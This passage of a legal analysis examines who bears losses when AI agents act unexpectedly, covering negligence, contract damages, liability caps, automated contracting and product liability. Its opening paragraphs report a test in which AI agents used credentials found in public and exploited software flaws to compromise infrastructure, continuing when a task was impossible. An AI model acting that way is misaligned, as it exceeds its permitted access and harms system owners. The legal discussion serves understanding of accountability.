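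OpenAI would have a better argument that Hugging Face should share the loss. The agents used credentials that Hugging Face's users had left in public, as well as flaws in Hugging Face's own software. A jury could reduce the damages if it thought Hugging Face had been careless about either. However, having unknown flaws isn't careless in itself. If it were, OpenAI's own defence would fail too.

The client in the invoice example could use parts of this record, because any developer that released an office agent after August 2026 should have known that agents sometimes use credentials they find and keep going when a task is impossible. But a court that found OpenAI careless would be ruling on models running with reduced safeguards, under instructions to hack, in a test that staff had already seen go wrong. OpenAI reports that when it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software,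 its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could be more than a hundred times lower. The developer of an agent that pays invoices could fairly say that its product is much closer to this setup than to the original test, and the client would still need evidence about deleted files.

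## Which losses a customer can recover under the contract

If the firm in the invoice example bought its agent directly from the developer, it can sue under that contract to recover the second $40,000 payment. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability for AI, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The firm must first show that the developer broke a promise in the contract. Foreseeability then also limits which losses the firm can recover.

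### What the developer promised

A developer might promise that its agent will produce a particular result, promise that it took reasonable care in building the agent, or promise almost nothing. An unplanned action by the agent is a breach of contract only if it conflicts with what the developer promised.

English law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into contracts for services. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, a law firm's guide, explains that suppliers often replace this promise with one to follow good industry practice. For agents, good practice might include testing before deployment, starting with tightly restricted tasks, and logging incidents. Suppliers rarely guarantee that an agent will act correctly.

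The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses promises that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation" and otherwise provides them "as is". The firm would therefore have to find a statement in the documentation that the second payment contradicts.

| The promise | Is the second $40,000 payment a breach? |
|---|---|
| The agent never pays the same invoice twice | Yes, however careful the developer was |
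| The agent works as the documentation describes | Yes, if the documentation describes a check for duplicates and the check failed |
| The developer used reasonable care and skill | Only if it did something careless, such as leaving out a cheap check |
| The agent comes "as is", with no other promise | Probably not |

A developer that promises a result can't argue in its defense that nobody could have predicted the failure. If the developer promises only reasonable care, the customer has to prove much the same carelessness as in negligence. Bristows points out that the customer must also prove that the carelessness caused the agent's mistake, which is difficult when the same system may behave differently next time.

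English courts may limit how much responsibility a developer can disclaim. They are reluctant to read a contract in a way that reduces a party's main obligation to a "mere declaration of intent". If a developer sells an agent that pays bills but disclaims all responsibility for how it pays them, a court might read the disclaimer narrowly. Bristows thinks it is unclear how far courts would go.

### From a broken crankshaft to a late ship

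Contract damages are meant to put the customer in the position it would have been in if the developer had kept its promise. Under section 347 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Remedies*, the customer can recover the lost value of the promised performance and other losses caused by the breach, minus any savings. Those other losses can be very large, so courts need a rule to limit which ones the customer can recover.

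The usual rule comes from the Court of Exchequer's *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854). A mill in Gloucester stopped when its crankshaft broke. The millers paid a carrier £2 4s to take the shaft to engineers in Greenwich, who would use it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier's neglect delayed the delivery, and the mill stood idle for several extra days. The court ordered a new trial because the jury should not have considered the millers' lost profits.

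In Hadley v Baxendale, the court held that a claimant can recover two kinds of loss. The first is loss "arising naturally" from the breach, in the usual course of things. The second is loss that both parties can reasonably be supposed to have had in mind, when they made the contract, as the probable result of a breach. If the customer has explained special circumstances to the other party, the second kind includes the loss that would ordinarily follow from a breach in those circumstances.

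The millers' claim failed both tests. Most millers who send away a broken shaft don't lose profits because it arrives late, since they might have a spare or their other machinery might also be out of order. The court also thought the carrier didn't know this mill depended on a quick delivery. If the carrier had known, it could have negotiated special terms about damages. According to the reported facts, the millers' servant did tell the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the court assumed otherwise.

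In *Victoria Laundry (Windsor) Ltd v Newman Industries* (1949), the seller delivered a boiler to a laundry about five months late. The Court of Appeal allowed the laundry to claim ordinary lost profits, but not the much higher profits it would have made from some dyeing contracts, because the seller did not know about those contracts. The court treated those higher profits as a different type of loss.

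In *Koufos v. C. Czarnikow, Ltd. (The Heron II)* (1967), the House of Lords considered how likely a loss must be for a customer to recover it. A ship carrying 3,000 tons of sugar reached Basrah nine days late, and the price had fallen by more than £1 a ton. The shipowner didn't know that the charterers planned to sell immediately, but did know that Basrah had a sugar market. The charterers recovered the difference in price. Lord Reid asked whether the loss was "not unlikely" to result from the breach, by which he meant a chance well below even, but "not very unusual and easily foreseeable". In his example, drawing a diamond from a pack of cards, a one in four chance, is not unlikely, but drawing the nine of diamonds, a one in 52 chance, is unlikely.

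The American version of the foreseeability rule, section 351 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, excludes loss that the party in breach had no reason to foresee, when the contract was made, as a probable result of the breach. A loss can be foreseeable because it follows in the ordinary course of events, or because of special circumstances that the party had reason to know. Courts may also limit damages for foreseeable losses to avoid disproportionate compensation. Kniffin, in *A Newly Identified Contract Unconscionability*, asks whether they should do so when the damages are one hundred times the contract price.

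### Did the developer accept the risk?

A foreseeable loss may still be too remote if nobody in the market would have expected the defendant to bear it. In *Transfield Shipping Inc. v Mercator Shipping Inc. (The Achilleas)* (2008), the charterers returned a ship nine days late. The owners had agreed to hire it to somebody else at $39,500 a day, and had to accept $31,500 a day to save the deal. They claimed the difference between those two rates for the whole of the new hire, $1,364,584. The charterers said they owed only the difference between the market rate and their own rate for the nine days, $158,301.

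The House of Lords awarded the smaller sum, but its judges gave different reasons, as the legal scholar Whayman explains. Lord Hoffmann accepted that the larger loss was foreseeable, but thought the charterers had not taken responsibility for it, because people in the shipping industry understood that liability for late return covered only the overrun period. He reasoned that people agree to contractual obligations voluntarily, and that anyone taking on a "large and unpredictable risk" would want a higher price.

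A developer selling an agent for $200 a month could use that reasoning to argue that no sensible customer would think the price insured it against losing its biggest deal. SCL's *Has Promoting Commercial Certainty Made the Law More Uncertain?* (2008) noted soon after the decision that the same question arises when software arrives late or doesn't meet its specification.

Later judges have narrowed the argument. *Commercial case updates*, by the barristers Patel and Hoffmann (2021), discusses the Privy Council's 2020 decision in *Global Water*. The government of the British Virgin Islands had hired a company to build a water treatment plant and, under a second contract signed the same day, to run it for 12 years. The government failed to prepare the site, so the company never built the plant, but it recovered the profits it would have made from running it. The Privy Council asked only whether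 that loss had been a "serious possibility". It saw no need to ask whether the government had accepted responsibility for the loss, because the case didn't involve unusual market movements or a general market understanding about responsibility. A developer would therefore need evidence that businesses generally understand that developers don't accept responsibility for large losses caused by their agents. In shipping, decades of judicial remarks provided such evidence, but the market for agents is only a few years old.

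### How the contract test differs from negligence

The contract test is usually harder on the claimant, but a customer can improve its position by speaking up before it signs.

| | Negligence | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| When does the court judge foresight? | When the defendant was careless | When the parties made the contract |
| How likely must the loss be? | A small but real risk can be enough | "Not unlikely", or a "serious possibility" |
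| Does it matter what the claimant told the defendant? | Usually not, since they may be strangers | Yes, because it can make an unusual loss recoverable |

The difference in dates can matter because knowledge about agents changes quickly. Suppose the firm bought its agent in March 2026 and the agent deleted the client's records in May. A court deciding a negligence claim could consider the PocketOS deletion in April, but a court applying section 351 would ask which losses the developer had reason to foresee in March. If the subscription renews every month, the firm might argue that each renewal is a new contract with a later date, though whether it is depends on the renewal terms.

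In *The Heron II*, Lord Reid justified the stricter contract test by pointing out that a customer who faces an unusual risk can mention it before agreeing, while a stranger injured by somebody's carelessness has no such chance. English customers can't avoid this test by suing in negligence instead. In *Wellesley Partners v Withers* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that the contract test applies when the claimant could sue the same defendant for the same carelessness in either contract or negligence.

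### Natural losses from a product that can do almost anything

A court applying the contract test takes the breach for granted and asks what losses would follow. A developer therefore doesn't answer the test by saying that nobody could have expected its agent to pay an invoice twice, and it matters little how rarely agents do so. What matters is how likely a particular loss is once the harmful action has happened, and a duplicate payment is almost certain to cost the firm at least some money.

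The Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Parsons v Uttley Ingham* (1978). A supplier installed a hopper for pig food but left its ventilator closed. The food went mouldy and 254 pigs died of an infection. The trial judge found that nobody would have expected slightly mouldy food to make pigs so ill, but the farmers still won. Lord Justice Scarman asked what the parties would have expected if the hopper failed to keep the food fit for pigs, and thought they would have seen illness as a serious possibility.

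But this depends on how the court describes the breach, which is why one of the judges in *Jackson v Royal Bank of Scotland* (2005) observed that the first part of the *Hadley* rule tends to beg the question. The stopped mill was not a natural result of the carrier's breach if that breach is described as delivering some goods late, but it was an obvious result if the breach is described as delivering late a part the mill couldn't run without.

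The same difficulty arises with agents. If the developer promised that the agent wouldn't pay twice, the second payment is the breach, and the loss of money follows immediately. If the developer promised only to use reasonable care, the breach might be inadequate testing, and the second payment is a consequence of that breach. The developer can then dispute whether the payment was foreseeable. A customer who was promised a result can therefore more easily prove both the breach and the loss.

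*Hadley* is also hard to apply to a general office agent because it refers to what happens in the "great multitude" of cases. One customer might use the agent to pay a $30 phone bill and another to pay a $3 million tax bill. The developer could argue that such a product has no usual course of things.

In *Cory v Thames Ironworks* (1868), the seller of a floating hull delivered it late. The seller thought the buyer would use it to store coal, the obvious use, but the buyer had a new and more profitable use in mind. The buyer couldn't recover the special profits, but did recover what it would have lost if it had wanted the hull for storing coal. The case suggests, by analogy, that a customer with an unusual use for an agent should at least recover what an ordinary customer would have lost.

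For an agent that can make payments, the ordinary losses are money sent wrongly and the cost of getting it back. For one that can delete files, they include the cost of restoring the files. The ordinary losses from a wrongly sent email are harder to identify because most such emails require little more than an apology. The firm may have to compensate the partner for the false insolvency email, but it is doubtful whether that is a usual result of email mistakes by a general assistant. The firm could argue this more easily if the developer had marketed the agent for writing to customers about debts and credit.

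### What the developer learns from a connected mailbox

A mailbox might contain an email explaining that the firm will lose a valuable contract if it can't pay a deposit on Friday. The millers in *Hadley* needed the carrier to know this kind of fact. In *The Heron II*, Lord Upjohn said that knowledge of special circumstances can be enough even if they are not a term of the contract. The firm could argue that it supplied this knowledge by connecting its mailbox.

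The argument that the developer knows everything its software can open probably fails for most details in the mailbox. The firm usually agrees to the developer's terms before it connects anything, so the information arrives too late, after the contract is made. The developer's employees don't normally read the email, and OpenAI's Services Agreement restricts OpenAI's use of customers' material to purposes such as providing the service, obeying the law and preventing abuse. The developer is in a similar position to a carrier, which isn't assumed to know the contents of the sealed letters it transports.

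A developer that offers connections to business mailboxes, payment cards and shared drives knows before the sale roughly what is at stake. It should expect that the card can pay real bills and that somebody needs the files. This supports recovery of ordinary losses, but not of the profit lost on a particular deal.

To recover more, a customer should explain the special circumstances to the developer's sales staff before signing. Typing them into the agent's instructions is less likely to help, because the contract has already been made and nobody at the company may see the message. A small business that subscribes through a website may have no salesperson to tell.

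### The duplicate payment and the lost contract

Suppose the second $40,000 payment uses up the firm's credit, so the firm can't pay the deposit on a new contract. It loses the contract and the $250,000 profit it expected to make. The supplier returns the extra payment after 30 days. At 12% annual interest, being without the money costs $40,000 × 0.12 × 30/365, or about $395.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable if the developer is in breach and the contract has no special terms? |
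|---|---|---|
| Interest for 30 days | $395 | Yes |
| Staff time spent getting the money back | $500 | Probably |
| Profit on the lost contract | $250,000 | Probably not, unless the developer had reason to know of it when the parties made their contract |

If the supplier becomes insolvent and never returns the money, the firm can add the $40,000 to its claim. It first has to make a reasonable effort to reduce its losses, for example by asking for a refund promptly or borrowing the deposit from a bank. An American court would also require reasonably certain proof of the $250,000 profit.

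The lost contract resembles the dyeing contracts in *Victoria Laundry*. Most businesses that pay a bill twice don't lose a major deal as a result. *Global Water* doesn't help the firm much, because the government there had signed both contracts, whereas the developer has never heard of the firm's new customer. Even if the firm had mentioned the deal to a salesperson, the lost profit would be about 104 times the $2,400 annual fee, and an American court might use section 351 to reduce the award.

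### Terms that replace the test

Most written contracts largely settle which losses a customer can recover, leaving little for a court to decide. OpenAI's Services Agreement excludes consequential damages, including lost profits, even if the company "knew or should have known that such damages were possible". With a few exceptions, telling OpenAI about special circumstances therefore doesn't make the resulting losses recoverable. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* exclude lost profits "even if foreseeable" and cap the company's total liability at $1,000.

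Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its API, which lets other software run its models. The liability clause, which the independent monitoring service ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, excludes consequential and similar damages, including lost profits, business, contracts, revenue and data. It caps other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

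OpenAI has a similar cap for businesses, which ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* recorded as still in force in August 2026. For test versions of products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability to "the lesser of $1,000 and Fees paid by Customer" in the previous 12 months. Under its agreement, OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services.

The next table applies those caps to a firm that never gets its $40,000 back, assuming the developer is in breach and no exclusion covers the payment.

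| Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Most the firm can recover under a 12-month cap | Most it can recover under Anthropic's beta terms |
|---|---|---|
| $400 (two months at $200) | $400 | $400 |
| $2,400 (12 months at $200) | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| $60,000 (12 months at $5,000) | $40,000 | $1,000 |

A firm on the $200 plan for a year recovers 6% of its loss. It would have needed to pay more than $3,333 a month to recover everything. Individuals face similar limits. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's consumer terms cap liability at the greater of 12 months' payments or $100, and Anthropic's cap it at the greater of six months' payments or $100. Somebody paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

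Whether an exclusion covers the $40,000 depends partly on what "consequential" means. English courts have traditionally read the word to mean losses of the second kind in *Hadley*, which depend on special circumstances. Under that reading, the lost money would remain recoverable up to the cap. Some recent English judges have doubted that reading. American lawyers often use the word more broadly, for losses beyond the value of the service. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that contracts commonly exclude the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, including lost revenue and data.

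Other terms require customers to supervise. OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs, for evaluating their accuracy and for all activities under its account. OpenAI's Service Terms make people who build customised versions of ChatGPT responsible for the actions and configurations they enable.

A duty to evaluate output makes sense for a chatbot, because the user can read an answer before relying on it, but much less sense for an agent that has already sent the payment. Bristows doubts whether courts will enforce such terms in the usual way once agents act without human checkpoints. The customer would have a stronger argument against such a term if the developer had advertised the agent as needing no supervision, and a weaker one if the customer had switched off the confirmations.

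OpenAI's caps and exclusions don't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct, so what the company knew matters again. If many customers had reported duplicate payments and a developer with similar terms kept selling the agent without adding even an inexpensive check for them, a customer could argue that this went well beyond ordinary carelessness. The cap would still apply to a single mistaken payment that nobody expected.

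### When a court will not enforce the terms

In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Other limits in a company's standard terms generally have to be reasonable, and the company must prove that they are. The court looks at what the parties knew, or should have known, when they made the contract, so a huge loss later doesn't by itself make a cap unreasonable.

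Courts have enforced some caps on software suppliers' liability and rejected others. In *St Albans v International Computers Ltd* (1996), faulty software overstated a district's population, so the council set a local tax too low and lost more than £1 million. The courts held that the supplier's £100,000 liability cap was unreasonable; the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a buyer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed computer system. The Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the price because two experienced businesses of similar bargaining power had agreed to it.

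A small firm that clicks "I agree" on a $200 subscription looks more like the council. It can't negotiate, and shopping around may not help, since ConductAtlas has found caps of this type on 281 platforms. But the developer can reasonably reply that it couldn't sell the agent so cheaply if it had to insure every customer's most valuable deal. A court would probably reject a $400 cap on a $40,000 duplicate payment more readily than the exclusion of $250,000 in lost profit. The Act may not apply if a foreign law governs the contract, unless the developer chose that law to avoid the Act.

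American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, but they seldom do so for businesses. A California statute also bars contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company can't use a damages limit to protect itself from liability for willful injury. The court left companies free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract, which is probably the firm's only claim here. Consumers have stronger protection in both the US and the UK. In the UK, for example, a business can't exclude a consumer's basic statutory rights over the quality of digital content.

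### People outside the contract

None of these terms binds the client or the partner, because they lack privity, the legal relationship between the parties to a contract. Solicitors Journal treats the lack of privity as a reason contract is less useful to outside victims, but it also protects them from a developer's cap on liability. If the client proves negligence and a loss of $100,000, the developer can't reduce the award by showing that the firm had paid only $2,400 in fees.

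But the developer may be able to recover that money from the firm. OpenAI's Services Agreement requires business customers to indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover its costs, for outsiders' claims related to the customers' applications or content. That content includes both what the firm gives the agent and what the agent produces, so OpenAI could argue that the false insolvency email was the firm's content.

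The firm could reasonably reply that English and American courts usually want clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's negligence. But the 12-month cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so if the partner won $100,000 from OpenAI and the indemnity covered it, the firm would owe OpenAI the full amount. The firm's own claim against OpenAI for the duplicate payment would still be capped at $2,400.

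## Purchases and promises an agent makes unexpectedly

An agent can also commit the firm that deploys it to a deal. Suppose a firm asks its agent to reorder 10 units of a part that normally costs $40, and the agent orders 1,000. If the firm has to honour the order, it owes the supplier $40,000 and will want the developer to cover its loss, but if it can cancel, it has little to claim from anyone. The developer's liability therefore depends partly on the outcome of the dispute between the firm and the supplier.

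### Whose order it is

American law treats the order as the firm's. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which Massachusetts enacted as *Automated transactions; contracts*, two computer programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters regarded such a program as its user's tool, with no will of its own. They thought programs might learn from experience and write their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt the law's definition of such programs if that happened.

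Section 14 prevents the firm from arguing that there is no contract because nobody approved it. The firm could still argue that the order was a mistake, but section 10, the act's rule on errors, gives it little help because the firm's own software made the error. Under West Virginia's version, *Effect of change or error*, a person who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's program can cancel if the program offered no chance to correct it. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This protects a customer who types 1,000 instead of 10 on a supplier's website.

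Another part of section 10 applies if the firm and the supplier agreed on a way to catch errors, such as a phone call to confirm any order above 100 units. If the firm followed the procedure and the supplier skipped a call that would have revealed the mistake, the firm can cancel the order. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, and the firm will usually have to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that something was wrong.

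Deployers may also have to pay for what an agent tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but a page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

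Moffatt won on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, not contract. The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced ones, plus interest and fees. It did not consider whether the airline could have foreseen that specific error. But a customer's reliance must be reasonable, so a customer would have a much weaker claim if a chatbot offered them a free trip around the world.

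### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Courts find it harder to establish what the other side knew when no person on either side saw the deal. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with such a case in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which another company, B2C2, traded automatically. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, and those orders ran down over the next six days. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed, and bought ether for them at the best price available.

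B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, in case Quoine's exchange ran short of orders. B2C2 sold about 309 ether at around that price in 13 trades, receiving more than 3,092 bitcoins. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoins per ether, it would have received about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed trades irreversible.

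Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew this or should have known. The court rejected the argument by four to one. The majority held that both sides' programs had worked as written and that the customers had assumed the exchange would not fail, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts.

The majority also held that B2C2 lacked the necessary knowledge. Its program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and the majority therefore considered what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote it until the trades. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.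 To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

The majority accepted that programmers are "not expected to be prophets", so a programmer need only know of the type of mistake, not its details. Negligence law similarly distinguishes the type of harm from the way it happens.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Mance thought Boonen's own reaction answered this, because Boonen had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since it could do so without harming B2C2 or anyone else.

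The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent. An agent running on a language model may respond differently to the same input, and probably nobody at the developer or the firm chose the price it agreed to. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count in such a case. If nobody's counts, a business could keep almost any windfall its agent obtained, because nobody would have known about the mistake in time.

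The user who typed the instruction is perhaps the best candidate, but "buy parts cheaply" is little evidence of what that person would have thought of a price of 40 cents. To apply Mance's test, a court needs to know only the terms of the deal and the state of the market. The test makes contracts less certain, though Mance would allow a court to refuse relief if a third party had since bought the goods in good faith.

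### A foreseeability test with two sides

UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations' commission on trade law, included a rule on unexpected actions in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Article 7 starts from the usual position. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person using the system, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to decide otherwise. Article 8 makes an exception. The other party is "not entitled to rely on that action" if both of these conditions hold in the light of all the circumstances:

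- The party using the system "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the first party did not expect it.

The parties can agree on a different rule. The model law has no force anywhere until a legislature enacts it, and countries that adopt it can leave out Article 8. The whole article is in square brackets, with a footnote offering it to states that want a specific rule. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide it published with the law that some drafting participants thought such a rule could interfere with domestic contract law, while others thought it would be useful in some countries.

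The firm wants to cancel the order for 1,000 units at the normal price of $40. Under the guide, the first condition depends on the particular action and the circumstances at the time, including the parties' past dealings. If the firm had bought 10 units a month for years and its agent had never got a quantity wrong, it could probably satisfy that condition. The condition concerns this particular order, so the supplier's reply that everybody knows agents make mistakes would not address it.

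The second condition is harder for the firm to meet. Suppliers often receive large orders, and one at full price gives them little reason for suspicion. Unless the supplier knew the firm's buying pattern, the firm probably has to pay.

If a $40 part is priced at 40 cents, 1,000 units cost $400, which is what the firm expected to spend on 10. Suppose the supplier's own sales agent agreed to that price, and the supplier now wants to cancel. The supplier could not reasonably have expected its agent to sell so low, and a buyer who saw the price would realise that, so the supplier can probably escape the sale under article 8. If an employee had mistyped the price instead, article 8 would not apply, but the ordinary law of mistake would probably produce the same result.

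The next table assumes that agents handle both sides of the deal and that a court extends the *Quoine* majority's approach to them.

| Order | Who wants to cancel | Result under article 8 | Result under the *Quoine* majority's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units at $40, from a new customer | The firm | The order stands | The order stands |
| 1,000 units at $40, after years of orders for 10 | The firm | The firm can probably cancel | The order probably stands |
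| 1,000 units at 40 cents | The supplier | The supplier can probably cancel | The sale probably stands, unless whoever set up the firm's agent meant to exploit such mistakes |

The results under article 8 depend on how a court establishes the state of mind of somebody who contracts through an automated system. The drafters considered a rule on this but decided to leave it to judges. The firm could argue that a reasonable person in its situation would not have seen the 40-cent price, because its agent did the buying. If a court accepted that, article 8 would have very little effect whenever both sides used agents. It would make more sense to ask what a person who saw the terms would have realised.

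Businesses that trade with each other regularly can set their own rules by contract without waiting for legislation. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* offers terms for a framework agreement, which the businesses could use, for instance, to require that a person confirm any unusually large order.

### Payments the customer did not want

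Banks and card companies often have to refund unauthorised payments. If a thief uses an American's card, a consumer who reports it properly typically loses no more than $50 on a credit card or $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

These limits don't normally help people whose own agents overspend. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that, under the federal rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts (Regulation E), a transfer is presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The consumer generally bears the loss unless the bank already knew that the agent no longer had permission, or the bank broke its own security procedures. The firm isn't a consumer, but Goodwin gives no reason to think a business would do better against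 its bank.

This is reasonable from the bank's side, because the bank sees valid credentials and not the instructions that the customer typed. It is less certain that courts will apply the rule to AI in the same way. After discussions with banks, technology companies and consumer advocates, the Consumer Bankers Association concluded that existing protections have an "uncertain application" to payments by agents. One difficulty is that Regulation E, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes, defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by a person other than the consumer, and an AI agent is not a person. If the agent's transfer therefore counts as the consumer's own, the consumer still bears the loss.

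European customers may have a better argument. Under the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, as Ashurst notes. In the UK, the payment provider generally bears the loss from unauthorised transactions. A British firm could argue that it consented to paying overdue invoices but not to paying the same invoice twice. Pinsent Masons describes a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The user has not approved any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases are unauthorised. In July 2026 the British government asked whether its rules on consent and liability should change for agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*.

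Better records could make these disputes easier to resolve. FBT Gibbons describes a Google protocol for agent payments that requires cryptographic signatures tying each transaction to limits the consumer has set. If the firm whose agent paid twice had signed a limit of one payment per invoice, it could easily prove that the second payment exceeded that limit. In the United States, though, this evidence would help more against the company that supplied the agent than against the bank.

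Even if the bank refuses a refund, the firm can usually demand the second $40,000 back from the supplier, who has no right to two payments for one invoice. But if the order for 1,000 units is a valid contract, the firm can't reclaim the $40,000 it pays for them, because the supplier is entitled to the money. In *Quoine*, the majority rejected an argument that B2C2 had been unjustly enriched, because valid contracts entitled it to the bitcoins.

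### What the firm can pass on

Suppose the order stands, and the firm keeps 10 units and sells the other 990 for half of what it paid. Those 990 units cost $39,600, so the firm loses $19,800. It can try to recover that from the company that sold it the agent. UNCITRAL's guide says the model law doesn't affect a user's claim against a provider over the design or operation of a system.

| What happened | What the firm should try first | What it may have left to claim |
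|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered 1,000 units at $40 and the order stands | Reselling the surplus | $19,800 |
| The agent ordered 1,000 units at $40 and the firm can cancel | Returning the goods | The cost of returning them |
| The agent carelessly promised a customer a discount | Disputing whether the customer reasonably relied on it | The discount and any legal costs |

The firm still has to prove that the seller breached their contract, and the limits on remote losses and the cap on damages still apply. If the cap is 12 months of fees and the subscription is $200 a month, the firm would recover at most $2,400 of the $19,800. If a different company built the underlying model, a negligence claim against that company would probably fail because the loss is purely economic.

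The two customers in *Quoine* could have faced a similar obstacle if Quoine had let the trades stand. Quoine's failure to update its program set off the trades, but its terms disclaimed responsibility for losses users suffered through using the exchange. The customers would have had to overcome that disclaimer to recover their losses from Quoine. Quoine became liable to B2C2 because it cancelled the trades.

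If the firm pays the supplier for an order that it could easily have cancelled, the developer can argue that the loss was avoidable. But to cancel under article 8, the firm must argue that it could not reasonably have expected the order, and the developer may cite that argument to show that the error was unforeseeable. The firm can still consistently argue that the developer should have foreseen the error, because a customer may have no reason to expect one particular order, while a developer that has tested the agent on thousands of orders should know that it sometimes gets quantities wrong.

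## Product liability and strict liability

In the earlier example of a million tasks, negligence law leaves five people with losses of $40,000 each. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders. Product liability and strict liability depend less on what the developer should have foreseen. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. Strict liability applies however careful the company was. Foreseeability still plays a role in both, but for the invoice agent it matters less than the fact that both usually exclude purely financial loss.

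### Defective designs

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) describes three kinds of defect in section 2:

- Manufacturing defect: the item departs from its intended design. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
- Design defect: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
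- Inadequate warnings: reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm.

The design test in section 2(b) is close to negligence. The client would have to describe a better design, such as an agent that keeps a copy of every file it deletes, and courts would weigh its costs and benefits much as they do under the Hand formula. The Restatement's commentary generally treats manufacturers as knowing the risks that experts in the field know or could discover, which include file deletion now that incidents have been published.

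Claimants would prefer to treat an agent's mistake as a manufacturing defect, because foreseeability is not part of that test. If the developer's specification requires the agent to ask before deleting anything, a run in which it deletes without asking departs from the specification, as a cracked bottle does. The usual reply is that every customer gets the same model, so any fault lies in the design. That is probably right, but it is harder to defend for agents than for earlier software, because an agent can behave differently from one run to the next.

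California also lets a claimant prove a design defect without proposing a better design. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The claimant doesn't have to show that the danger itself was foreseeable. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court confined this test to accidents that people can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary consumers know that a car shouldn't explode while waiting at a traffic light, but most don't know how its wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. They can probably also judge that software for paying bills shouldn't delete a client's records, even if the steps that led to the deletion were complicated.

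Each new report of an agent's mistake makes the danger easier for a developer to foresee, which helps a claimant under section 2(b). Such reports may also weaken a claim under the consumer expectations test by lowering what ordinary users expect. If users expect agents to delete the wrong file occasionally, an agent that does so is no more dangerous than they expected.

### Whether an agent is a product

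Section 19 of the same Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, along with things such as electricity that people buy and use in a similar enough way. Software doesn't clearly fit this definition. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because product liability covers physical things, not ideas. The court suggested in passing that product liability might apply to software that fails to do its job.

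A federal judge in Florida drew a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its characters for months, killed himself. The judge held that the app could be a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. But the judge decided only that the case could continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

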